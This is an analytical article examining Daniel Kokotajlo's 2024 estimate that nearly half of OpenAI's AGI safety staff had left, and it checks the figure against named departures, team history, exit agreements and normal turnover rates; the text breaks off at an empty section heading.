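# Daniel Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left

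## The Fortune interview of August 2024 and its background

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that nearly half of the people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the company had left within several months. OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Kokotajlo gave the estimate to Sharon Goldman, who then covered AI for the business magazine Fortune. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety were left.

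The difference is about 14 people, or 47 per cent of the starting group, which fits the headline's "nearly half". Goldman paraphrased Kokotajlo's figures and put "about" before both, so his exact wording is unknown. A month later, in a piece on other departures, Fortune (2024) attributed to him the claim that half of OpenAI's AI safety staff had left. The missing "nearly" matters little, but "AI safety staff" is a different group from "AGI safety staff", because OpenAI also employed people to work on the safety of its existing products. Goldman had mentioned those people separately from the 30.

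### AGI and AGI safety

In its charter, a statement of principles from 2018, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldman's paraphrase sets the bar slightly lower, at systems that can do such work as people now do it. Nothing in the estimate turns on the difference, and AGI here means AI able to do most of the economically valuable work that humans do. OpenAI also committed itself in the charter to the research needed to make AGI safe. (Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since published newer principles that put less weight on AGI, as heise reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but the charter was the company's stated position in 2024.)

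Goldman describes AGI safety as the search for techniques to ensure that a future AGI system does not pose a catastrophic or even existential danger, for instance by escaping human control. Work on the safety of current products instead aims to stop chatbots already on the market from producing racist abuse, writing malware or explaining how to make a biological weapon.

The two kinds of work can call for different methods. A standard way to make a chatbot behave well is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. This only works if people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that people will not reliably be able to do this for systems much smarter than they are, so the method will not carry over. It proposed research on alternatives,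 such as using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, or training misaligned models (ones with aims their makers did not intend) on purpose to see whether the available tests catch them.

The distinction is not sharp in practice. Goldman points out that AGI safety researchers devised some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models. A researcher could therefore fall into both categories, and Goldman does not say how Kokotajlo classified such people.

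Some prominent AI researchers doubted that AGI safety deserved the attention it was getting. Goldman cites Andrew Ng, a cofounder of Google Brain, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta, who held that talk of an AI threat to humanity was overhyped and that AGI was still decades away. Their objection is relevant to how much the departures mattered, but not to how many there were.

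### Kokotajlo's position at OpenAI

According to his own short biography, Kokotajlo left a doctorate in philosophy to work at AI Impacts and then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, two research groups concerned with the long-run effects of AI. He joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, working on how companies and governments should manage AI rather than on building it. The company asked him to forecast AI progress, according to a June 2024 New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, also called forecasting part of his job.

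In his previous job, Kokotajlo had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. By June 2024 he gave it an even chance of arriving by 2027, and he put the probability that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. In 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety". He quit in April 2024, telling his team by email that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

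When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which put at risk vested equity that he valued at roughly $1.7 million, most of what he owned. TIME later reported the sum as about $2 million. Refusing left him free to criticise the company under his own name, though confidentiality agreements still bound him.

He used that freedom in June 2024, when he helped to organise an open letter from current and former AI company employees asking for whistleblower protection. In the week before Goldman's article, he and a former colleague, William Saunders, wrote to the California state senator Scott Wiener that OpenAI's objections to Wiener's AI safety bill, SB 1047, did not seem to be in good faith. He was therefore a public opponent of the company when he gave Fortune the figure, and had a reason to notice departures and to stress them. He had also been willing to give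 up a lot for the right to speak, which is evidence that he was sincere, though not that his figure was accurate.

Kokotajlo was better placed to know the original size of the AGI safety staff than the later figure of 16. He had spent about two years at OpenAI, close to the subject, and could say roughly how many colleagues worked on AGI safety while he was there. By August he had been gone for four months, and in Goldman's chronology every departure she lists by name came after his own. He would have had to learn of those departures from public announcements or from people still at the company. He told Goldman that he had friends still working on AGI safety at OpenAI, so he could plausibly have heard from them, but she does not report how he arrived at the number. The published accounts of his job do not suggest that he ever had access to personnel records.

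In the interview, Kokotajlo described his impression that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been "consolidating power" since the boardroom crisis of November 2023, but said he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes. He made this caveat about the company's leadership and attached no similar one to the staff count, although he was at least as far removed from the company on that subject.

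### From the Superalignment team to the new safety committee

The crisis he referred to came a few months after OpenAI had made its largest public promise on AGI safety. On 5 July 2023 the company announced the Superalignment team, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems follow human intent). OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team included members of the company's earlier alignment team and researchers from elsewhere in the company. Its stated target was superintelligence, which lies beyond AGI, and OpenAI said it had deliberately chosen the harder target. The company described this work as an addition to its existing efforts on the safety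 of models like ChatGPT, a division much like the one Goldman drew a year later.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI announced that its board had removed Altman as chief executive. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it and cited no dispute over safety. The remaining directors were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and personally told Altman about it, according to Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. The staff rebelled, Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part, and Altman returned within days.

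Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, lost their seats when he returned. In messages to the staff, Altman and Bret Taylor set out a new initial board with Taylor as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, who kept his seat. Goldman describes the three who left as focused on AGI safety, and Kokotajlo told her that their removal "sort of sealed the deal" for him, although he had already begun to think about leaving. Altman regained his own seat on 8 March 2024, when OpenAI also added three new directors.

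Sutskever stayed on the payroll for another six months but never came back to work, according to people familiar with the Superalignment team who spoke to Kahn. They said he had no access to the team's research after November and played no part in directing it. On 14 May 2024 he announced that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within hours. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, grouped the two resignations with three earlier exits, including Kokotajlo's, and wrote that observers were asking whether the company's safety team was being gradually hollowed out.

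Three days later, Leike publicly criticized OpenAI's priorities. The same day, news outlets confirmed that the company had dissolved the Superalignment team, as Popular Science reported in *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. The team had existed for ten months. OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on it that it was reassigning them within the company.

That reassignment matters for interpreting Kokotajlo's figure because dissolving a team doesn't remove its members from the staff. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of those who remained had moved to other teams, where OpenAI permitted them to work on similar projects. A former Superalignment researcher could therefore still be among the 16 he estimated were left.

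On 28 May 2024, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise the full board on critical safety decisions across the company's projects. Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, Altman and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Five of the company's technical and policy experts joined them, including the heads of Preparedness (which measured whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm), Safety Systems (which handled guardrails and safety evaluations) and alignment science. The head of alignment science, the cofounder John Schulman, left for the rival company Anthropic in August.

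On 8 August OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter to its board and to the committee. Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and his research includes how attackers get round the safeguards on language models. His appointment gave the board a technical specialist in AI safety but added nobody to the research staff. We cannot infer from his appointment or from the committee how many people were working on AGI safety that summer.

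The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's processes and safeguards within 90 days. Counted from the announcement, the 90 days ended on 26 August 2024, the day Fortune published its interview with Kokotajlo. Three weeks later, OpenAI reported the outcome in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) and made the committee an independent oversight body of the board, with Kolter as chair.

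### The article and its update

Fortune published Goldman's article online at 4 p.m. New York time on 26 August. According to a note at the end dated 27 August, the magazine updated the story to include statements from an OpenAI spokesperson. The statement appears in the first half of the article, but several paragraphs later there is still a line saying that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

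Most likely, OpenAI had not answered by the time of publication but sent a statement within a day, and an editor added it without deleting the sentence that said OpenAI had not responded. The article is therefore evidence only that OpenAI was silent on the first day. The statement repeats almost word for word what a spokesperson had told the New York Times in June about the whistleblowers' letter.

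Fortune had been following the departures since the spring. In May, Kahn counted at least six safety researchers from different teams, besides Sutskever and Leike, whom OpenAI had lost in recent months. Without the total number of safety staff, readers couldn't tell whether those eight departures were a large share of a group of 30 or a small share of a group of 200. Kokotajlo supplied that total, which was a good part of what made his figure newsworthy.

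Kokotajlo is the only source Goldman cites for the total of 30 and the 16 who remained. She names some of the people who had left, but neither she nor Kokotajlo published a list of either group, and she reports no figure from OpenAI. Kahn's article in May had drawn on about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, who all spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, their vested equity or both.

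## What the count measured and how far it can be checked

Kokotajlo seems to have counted how many people from a fixed group still worked at OpenAI. Goldman wrote about staff who "once focused" on the long-term risks of AI, and about 30 people who "had been working" on AGI safety, of whom about 16 remained. This kind of figure, called a cohort count, follows a set of people over time and ignores anyone who joins later. A headcount would include new hires, since it counts everyone doing a certain kind of work on a given date.

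The share of staff who have left and the change in headcount can give very different impressions. Suppose a company has ten safety researchers in January, and by August five have left and the company has hired five others. Half the original researchers have left, but the headcount is still ten.

According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, an October 2024 newsletter article, OpenAI grew from 770 employees at the time of the boardroom crisis to 1,700 less than a year later. Some of the new employees may have worked on AGI safety, and a cohort count would leave them out. We can therefore use the estimate to judge roughly how much of the experienced staff had left, but not how many people were working on AGI safety at OpenAI in August 2024, or even whether that number was falling.

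It is also unclear when the group numbered 30. Kokotajlo described a slow and steady exodus in 2024, so he probably meant the start of that year, but he might have been counting everyone he had known in the field since he joined in 2022. We also don't know whether the 16 who remained were all still doing AGI safety work. Goldman's opening sentence is about people who left the company, so someone who stayed but switched to improving ChatGPT would presumably still count as one of the 16.

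Both of his numbers are approximate, so the 47 per cent figure is too. If "about 30" could mean 28 to 32, and "about 16" could mean 15 to 17, then between 11 and 17 people had left, or 39 to 53 per cent of the group. "Nearly half" is a fair summary of that range.

### The named departures

The number of people who left is easier to check than the number who stayed, because many of the names of those who left are public. Goldman names ten: Sutskever, Leike and eight people who left after them.

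In May 2024 The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Vox's count of at least seven AGI safety employees who had left since November 2023. The seven were Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Cullen O'Keefe, and two members of the Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI had dismissed over alleged leaks. An informal list that circulated the same month also had seven names, but it left out O'Keefe, who had worked on policy and law, and included Ryan Lowe, who had worked closely with Leike.

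Combining the informal list with Goldman's ten names gives 15 people, or 16 with O'Keefe. Goldman and The Decoder supply most of the details in the table below. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* places Saunders on the Superalignment team, and Leike described Burns's work on the AXRP podcast, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The details about Wu come from Obsolete. Fortune (2024) reported where Sutskever and Leike went next, and Fortune (2025) reported Schulman's moves. Markov's new employer comes from Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2025).

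| Person | Work at OpenAI | Exit | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-head of Superalignment | May 2024 | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | Co-head of Superalignment | May 2024 | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Cofounder, head of alignment science | August 2024 | Anthropic, then the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati |
| Jeffrey Wu | Researcher, a lead author of the paper on the language model GPT-2 | July 2024 | Not reported |
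| Collin Burns | Superalignment; led work on how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones | May to August 2024 | Not reported |
| Todor Markov | Researcher | May to August 2024 | Anthropic |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda | AGI safety; exact roles not reported | May to August 2024 | Not reported |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment | Dismissed by May 2024 | Not reported |
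| Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment | Dismissed by May 2024 | Not reported |
| William Saunders | Superalignment | February 2024 | Not reported |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April 2024 | Not reported |
| Ryan Lowe | Worked closely with Leike | By May 2024 | Not reported |
| Cullen O'Keefe (borderline) | Policy and law | By May 2024 | Institute for Law & AI |

Fifteen is very close to the 14 that Kokotajlo's figures imply. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the total depends on whom one counts:

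- Kokotajlo may not have included himself, which would bring the total to exactly 14.
- He described people "individually giving up", which does not fit the two men OpenAI dismissed. Without them the total is 13.
- Sutskever, Leike and Schulman were senior leaders, and leaving out all three gives 12.
- Counting policy staff adds O'Keefe and makes 16. Excluding everyone in policy and governance would remove Kokotajlo as well.

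If we exclude Kokotajlo, the two people who were dismissed and the three leaders, nine leavers remain, or 30 per cent of a group of 30. Counting everyone and adding O'Keefe gives 16, or 53 per cent. The total could also shift slightly because Vox began counting in November 2023, while Kokotajlo spoke only of 2024, so anyone on the May lists who left in the last weeks of 2023 would not belong in his figure. The main uncertainty here is exactly when Lowe and O'Keefe left.

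Kokotajlo probably did not mean the narrowest version. Goldman presents Schulman as one of the departing AGI safety researchers and mentions Sutskever and Leike alongside them, which suggests that senior staff were not excluded. The most natural reading of the names gives a total of 14 or 15.

The list may also be missing people. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and most of them had held jobs in AI safety, alignment research or policy, as Goldman reported. The table includes four of the twelve (Kokotajlo, Saunders, Wu and Markov) but not the other eight, including Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry and Carroll Wainwright. The Decoder reported that the twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, which doesn't establish who left during the months Kokotajlo was describing. If several of the eight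 left in those months and counted as AGI safety staff, the number of leavers would be above 15.

### The size of the original group

The best public evidence on the starting figure of 30 comes from Leike. In the AXRP interview, published in July 2023, he said that the Superalignment team had "about 20-ish people" and might have 30 by the end of the year. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with its own podcast, that the team had about 20 people and that he expected to hire at least ten more by the end of the year. He added that the total would probably exceed 100 if it included everyone at OpenAI working on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most of that work was on current products, so it falls outside what Kokotajlo was counting.

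Kokotajlo's group was probably wider than Superalignment, since he worked on governance and Goldman used the phrase "issues related to AGI safety". Leike told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's Policy Research team was evaluating models for dangerous capabilities and trying to get agreement on when AI developers should stop. People doing that work would seem to qualify. The 30 could therefore be the 20 people on Superalignment in mid-2023 plus about ten from other teams.

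But the team had probably grown by the time people began to leave. Roughly 25 people were still on it when OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, and by then it had lost Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov and Saunders. Unless OpenAI had hired replacements in the meantime, the team alone would have had about 30 members at its peak, as Leike had predicted. If Kokotajlo also meant to include governance and policy researchers, his 30 is more likely to be too low than too high.

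Kokotajlo may instead have been thinking mostly of Superalignment. If the eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike were all among the team's 25 members, 17 would have remained, close to his figure of 16. However, the available accounts place only Burns on the team. Schulman may not have been among the 25, since he took over responsibility for the work when Leike resigned.

The effect of an error in the starting figure depends on whether the number who left or the number who remained is right. The table shows the share of the group that had left if it started with 25 or 35 people, first assuming that 14 left and then assuming that 16 remained. Neither Kokotajlo nor Fortune gave these percentages, which come from simple division.

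| Original group | Share gone if 14 left | Share gone if 16 remained |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 56% | 36% |
| 30 | 47% | 47% |
| 35 | 40% | 54% |

If the original group was larger than Kokotajlo thought, the true share could be either lower or higher than he said. The named departures give some reason to prefer the middle column, because if the group had started with 25 people and 16 remained, only nine would have left, fewer than the ten Goldman names. The number who stayed is the hardest of the three numbers to check, since people seldom announce that they are staying.

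No one, including OpenAI, appears to have published another count of the same group. The company's statement to Goldman did not address the numbers. OpenAI could easily have corrected a gross error, so its silence supports the estimate, but only slightly, because a company may have other reasons not to discuss its staffing. Vox's count in May covered people who had left but gave no total for the group they came from. The figure of about 200 safety staff is from 2026 and does not track the same people.

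### How the figure changed in repetition

Other outlets had no second figure, so they repeated Kokotajlo's, and several misreported it. The most common mistake was to misidentify the group he had counted. Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* treated the 30 people as the Superalignment team and called Kokotajlo a former member of it. He had worked in governance, and Gizmodo's article in May had listed him separately from the team's members. The Tech.co article correctly subtracted 14 departures from 30 to get 16 people remaining.

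The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* first describes those who left as about half of OpenAI's "AGI/ASI safety researchers" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), then in the next paragraph as about half of "the company's safety researchers". The second phrase also includes everyone working on the safety of current models. If Leike's figure of more than 100 people is a reasonable guide to the larger group's size, 14 departures would be less than 14 per cent of it.

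Other reports said that more than half had left, although by Kokotajlo's numbers fewer than half had. The summary of an article about the interview on the technology site Windows Central says OpenAI lost "almost half" of the Superalignment team, but the body says "more than half". Obsolete named the right group but wrote that Fortune had reported that more than half of it had left.

Windows Central also wrote that Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI until early 2023. Goldman's article and The Decoder's May report both give April 2024. The error matters for judging him as a source because someone who left in early 2023 would have left before OpenAI created the Superalignment team that July, and would have been gone for well over a year when he gave the interview.

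Some of Fortune's own later articles also reported the estimate less carefully. In September, Hetzner (2024) changed it to half of all AI safety staff in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, but at least attributed the claim to Kokotajlo. On 24 October, Meyer (2024) wrote in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that by August it "had become clear" that around half of the company's "safety-focused staff" had left. He did not mention Kokotajlo, so a reader would have taken one former employee's estimate for an established fact. No new evidence about the size of the group had appeared since August. In January 2025, an article about the safety researcher Steven Adler's departure from OpenAI again attributed the figure to Kokotajlo (Fortune, 2025).

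## Why they left: the competing explanations

Kokotajlo told Goldman that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were giving up one at a time. She linked this to OpenAI's growing focus on products. If he was right, about 14 people who knew the company well had lost faith in its handling of AGI. We can conclude much less from the departures if most of these people simply found better jobs.

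### Kokotajlo's account

Kokotajlo believed that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and unprepared for the consequences, and he suspected that the others had resigned for similar reasons. He also described changes that would make working there less attractive to an AGI safety researcher. He said that colleagues focused on AGI safety were losing influence, that those who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. He had the impression, too, that Altman and Brockman had been gathering power since the board crisis.

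Kokotajlo was also disappointed that OpenAI opposed the California bill SB 1047. By his account, people at OpenAI and elsewhere in the industry had a plan in 2022 for companies to assess the long-term risks of AGI, promise in advance how they would react if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and offer those promises to legislators as a template. He called OpenAI's opposition "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. But OpenAI came out against the bill only in August 2024, when most of the people on the list of departures had already left. Its opposition may have resulted from the change he described, but it can't have caused many of the departures.

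These claims are consistent with each other, but Kokotajlo gave little evidence for them. Goldman reports no example of a paper that OpenAI suppressed or delayed, and he told her that he could not speak to the reasoning behind every resignation. She adds that OpenAI had recently hired a chief financial officer, a chief product officer and a head of strategic initiatives. A company growing as fast as OpenAI would probably need such people regardless of its views on AGI.

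### What the leavers said

Leike explained his departure more fully in posts on X in May 2024. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted far more effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. But in his closing message to OpenAI's employees, he said he believed they could bring about the cultural change he thought the company needed (Goldman, 2024).

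About six people familiar with the Superalignment team corroborated his complaint about computing power. They told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the 20 per cent OpenAI had promised to provide over four years. It got far less through the company's quarterly budget, and management routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. According to the same people, Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

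It is harder to establish that OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On the second reading, OpenAI would have had to provide only about 4 per cent when it dissolved the team after ten months, and on the third even less. A total far below 20 per cent therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI was behind schedule. The refused requests are better evidence that the team was a low priority.

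Kahn's sources also disagreed about when the chip shortage began. Five said access to chips got worse after the board crisis, and sources told Kahn that without Sutskever the team had nobody with enough standing to argue for its share. This fits Kokotajlo's impression of a shift in power. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start, in which case OpenAI had never backed it as strongly as its announcement implied.

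Saunders gave a reason much like Leike's. The Decoder reports that he told a podcast that OpenAI had become more of a product company and that he "didn't want to end up working on the Titanic of AI".

OpenAI conceded part of the charge that it rushed its products. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had hurried the safety tests of its model GPT-4o. According to The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns*, one spokesperson replied that the launch "didn't cut corners", but an unnamed representative acknowledged that OpenAI had compressed the review into a single week. Because GPT-4o was a current product, the hurried tests are evidence about the company's general priorities more than about its AGI safety research.

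Schulman gave a different explanation when he moved to Anthropic in August. He wrote that he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he was confident his old teams would thrive without him, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*. He also denied that he was leaving because OpenAI failed to support alignment research. His stated reason is plausible even though he was already head of alignment science, because running a department leaves little time for research.

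Sutskever was even more positive. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a great deal to him personally.

Of the 15 people on the combined list of leavers, three (Kokotajlo, Leike and Saunders) gave reasons that support Kokotajlo's account. Schulman and Sutskever gave other reasons, and OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. Neither Goldman nor the list that circulated in May gives any reason for the remaining eight. Two of those eight, Wu and Markov, later asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which suggests that they were unhappy with the company by 2025 but doesn't show why they left in 2024.

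### How much silence can tell us

Until late May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to criticise it. The journalist Kelsey Piper obtained the exit agreement and described it in Vox, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

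In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo explained that he refused because he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he did not yet know what he would want to say.

OpenAI backed down within days of Piper's article. Altman wrote that he had not known about the equity provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. On 23 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the terms were mutual, and said it would remove those terms from future exit paperwork. The user who had started the LessWrong discussion later wrote that OpenAI had given Kokotajlo his equity back, which he could not have counted on when he refused to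 sign.

Few people announced that they were free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, took this as a sign that many might still be bound. Piper disagreed in the comments. She wrote that every former employee she had asked had received a release, and that the only exceptions she knew of among people who had signed after 2019 were mutual agreements, including Sutskever's.

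Other commenters on the same post described what still kept people quiet. One had received a release but still felt bound not to mention that the agreement had ever existed, and wrote to OpenAI to ask for permission. Another, who had gone on to work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, thought that other pressures mattered more than the non-disparagement terms. Confidentiality agreements covered whatever employees had seen inside the company. An AI company could also collaborate less with its critics or make life harder for their friends on the staff, and many researchers preferred to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. The open letter that Kokotajlo helped to organise in June also blamed confidentiality agreements for employees' silence, as Platformer reported in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

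Silence from people who left is poor evidence that they were content, especially before 23 May. Saunders answered "no comment" when he announced his resignation and was asked why he had quit, but a few months later he compared the company to the Titanic.

Friendly farewell statements need similar care. Sutskever's praise of OpenAI is weak evidence of his views because his non-disparagement agreement was mutual and OpenAI did not lift it. Schulman's kind words are stronger evidence because he left after OpenAI had promised to drop the non-disparagement clause.

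The agreements probably also biased public accounts of the departures in the other direction. When criticism could cost people most of what they owned, only those with very strong objections were likely to speak up. Kokotajlo was one of them, and his colleagues may have left with milder complaints or none.

### OpenAI's reply

In its statement to Fortune, OpenAI did not respond to any of this. A spokesperson said that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk, and welcomed rigorous debate. The Verge had printed almost the same statement, from spokesperson Taya Christianson, in its July article on the hurried tests of GPT-4o. Counting a June version in the New York Times, OpenAI had used the statement three times in three months, so it was evidently a stock reply to criticism on safety.

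Altman and Brockman had made a more substantial case in their May reply to Leike. They wrote that OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and that empirical understanding could help show the way forward. Kahn took this to mean that the company would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical work on making future models safe. On this view, OpenAI still cared as much about the danger but had changed its research strategy, and people who preferred the old strategy might well leave.

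OpenAI also argued that safety had never been one team's job. In a safety update on 21 May, four days after news of the Superalignment team's dissolution, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its safety work "has always happened across OpenAI" and ranged from current models to much more capable future ones. Some outsiders thought the reorganisation might help. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the Superalignment researchers from the rest of the research staff might have been a mistake all along, partly because it could set the two groups against each other. A safety researcher who works beside the people training a model can also learn about problems sooner. Kokotajlo partly agreed, acknowledging that similar work was continuing on other teams.

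The Information nevertheless thought critics had good reason to be sceptical, because the new structure seemed to put more power directly in Altman's hands. The reorganisation argument also has a more basic flaw as an answer to Kokotajlo, because it explains why the Superalignment team disappeared but not why people left OpenAI altogether. The reorganisation may even have added to the departures, since eight of the ten people Goldman names left after it.

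### Ordinary turnover and rival offers

People with no connection to AGI safety were leaving too. Peter Deng, OpenAI's vice president of consumer product, left in the same week as Schulman, and Brockman began a sabbatical that he said would last until the end of the year. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that only three of the company's eleven founders were still there. Murati and McGrew, who according to Kahn's sources had been involved in refusing the Superalignment team's requests, both resigned in September. Frustration over AGI safety is unlikely to explain all of these exits.

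To judge whether the AGI safety staff left unusually fast, we need a normal departure rate for comparison. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to calculate the share of new employees still at each company two years after joining. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the hiring period as 2021 to early 2023. OpenAI kept 67 per cent of these employees, a smaller share than Anthropic or Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind.

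Kokotajlo was apparently describing the eight months from January to August 2024, a third of two years. If people leave at a steady rate, a company that keeps 67 per cent of them over two years keeps about 87.5 per cent in each eight-month period, because 0.875 cubed is about 0.67. At that rate, OpenAI would lose 12.5 per cent in eight months, or about four people out of 30. The table applies the same calculation to the other companies, and its last row works backwards from Kokotajlo's figures.

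| Group | Share kept after two years | Departures from 30 people in eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 4 |
| Meta | 64% | 4 |
| AGI safety staff, by Kokotajlo's count | 15% (implied) | 14 |

Normal turnover and chance are unlikely to explain 14 departures, even in a group of only 30 people. If each person decides independently whether to leave, the chance of losing 14 or more reaches 5 per cent only if the company normally loses about 31 per cent of its staff in eight months. At that rate, it would keep a third of its staff after two years, whereas OpenAI kept two thirds. At OpenAI's actual rate, the chance is far below one in 10,000. Even 11 departures, the lowest number consistent with Kokotajlo's rounding, would have a chance of less than one in 1,000.

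These probabilities are too small to take literally, because the 30 people did not decide independently. Leike's resignation and the end of the team affected many of them at once, and when a respected colleague moves to a rival, others may follow. But departures prompted by such events are not ordinary turnover either.

The time period is a more serious uncertainty. If Kokotajlo was counting from 2022 rather than from the start of 2024, the losses should be compared with two years of normal turnover, or about ten people out of 30. The chance of losing 14 or more would then be about 8 per cent, so chance could explain the departures, though he more likely meant the shorter period. SignalFire's rate also covers all kinds of employees in their first two years, and researchers who have stayed longer may leave at a different rate.

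The departures also look fast compared with other figures. SignalFire (2026) put attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9 per cent. Taken as an annual rate, that means a group of 30 would lose about two people in eight months. A closer parallel is the team behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left the company. That is 45 per cent, almost the same share as Kokotajlo's, but those departures took about five years from the paper's publication in 2021.

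Rival offers could still explain part of the difference. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Some of that is to be expected, because OpenAI was larger and had more people to lose. Researchers who have worked on the most advanced models are in such demand that even companies founded by such researchers struggle to keep them. By August 2026, Thinking Machines, the startup Murati founded after OpenAI, had lost four of its cofounders within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

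Someone can also leave because of both discontent and a good offer. An AGI safety researcher who was unhappy at OpenAI in 2024 could go to Anthropic and continue much the same research, as Leike did. But the job market also made it easy for OpenAI's other researchers to leave, so it does not explain why the AGI safety staff left so much faster than the company's usual rate. Ordinary turnover probably accounts for about four of the 14 departures. Discontent of the kind Leike and Saunders described is the most likely main cause of the rest, although we know too few people's reasons to say how many shared it.

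### The sceptics

Ng, Li and LeCun did not offer another reason for the departures, but their view that AGI is decades away implies that the loss was minor. OpenAI could lose a dozen specialists in 2024 and still have plenty of time to replace them. According to Goldman, they also thought that attention to AGI was doing harm. In their view, the real threats to humanity were ones such as climate change and pandemics, which AI could help fight, and fear of AGI would produce laws like SB 1047 that stifled innovation and punished model developers. They pointed out that much of the worry came from people whose funders had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in threats to human survival.

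When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it wrote that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI. A manager who held the opposite view could reasonably have moved money and chips from AGI safety to products. But by the company's own stated beliefs, the loss of these researchers was serious.

By late 2026 a number of leading researchers expected AGI within a few years rather than decades, which also counts against the sceptics' timetable. On that timeline, there is much less time to train replacements than the sceptics assumed, though this doesn't show that the departed staff's research at OpenAI would have worked.

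## What later evidence shows about OpenAI's safety staffing

In the two years after Kokotajlo's interview, OpenAI had time to replace the people it had lost. Nobody appears to have counted its AGI safety staff again, so the evidence comes from broader staff totals and from what happened to its AGI safety teams.

### How many people work on safety

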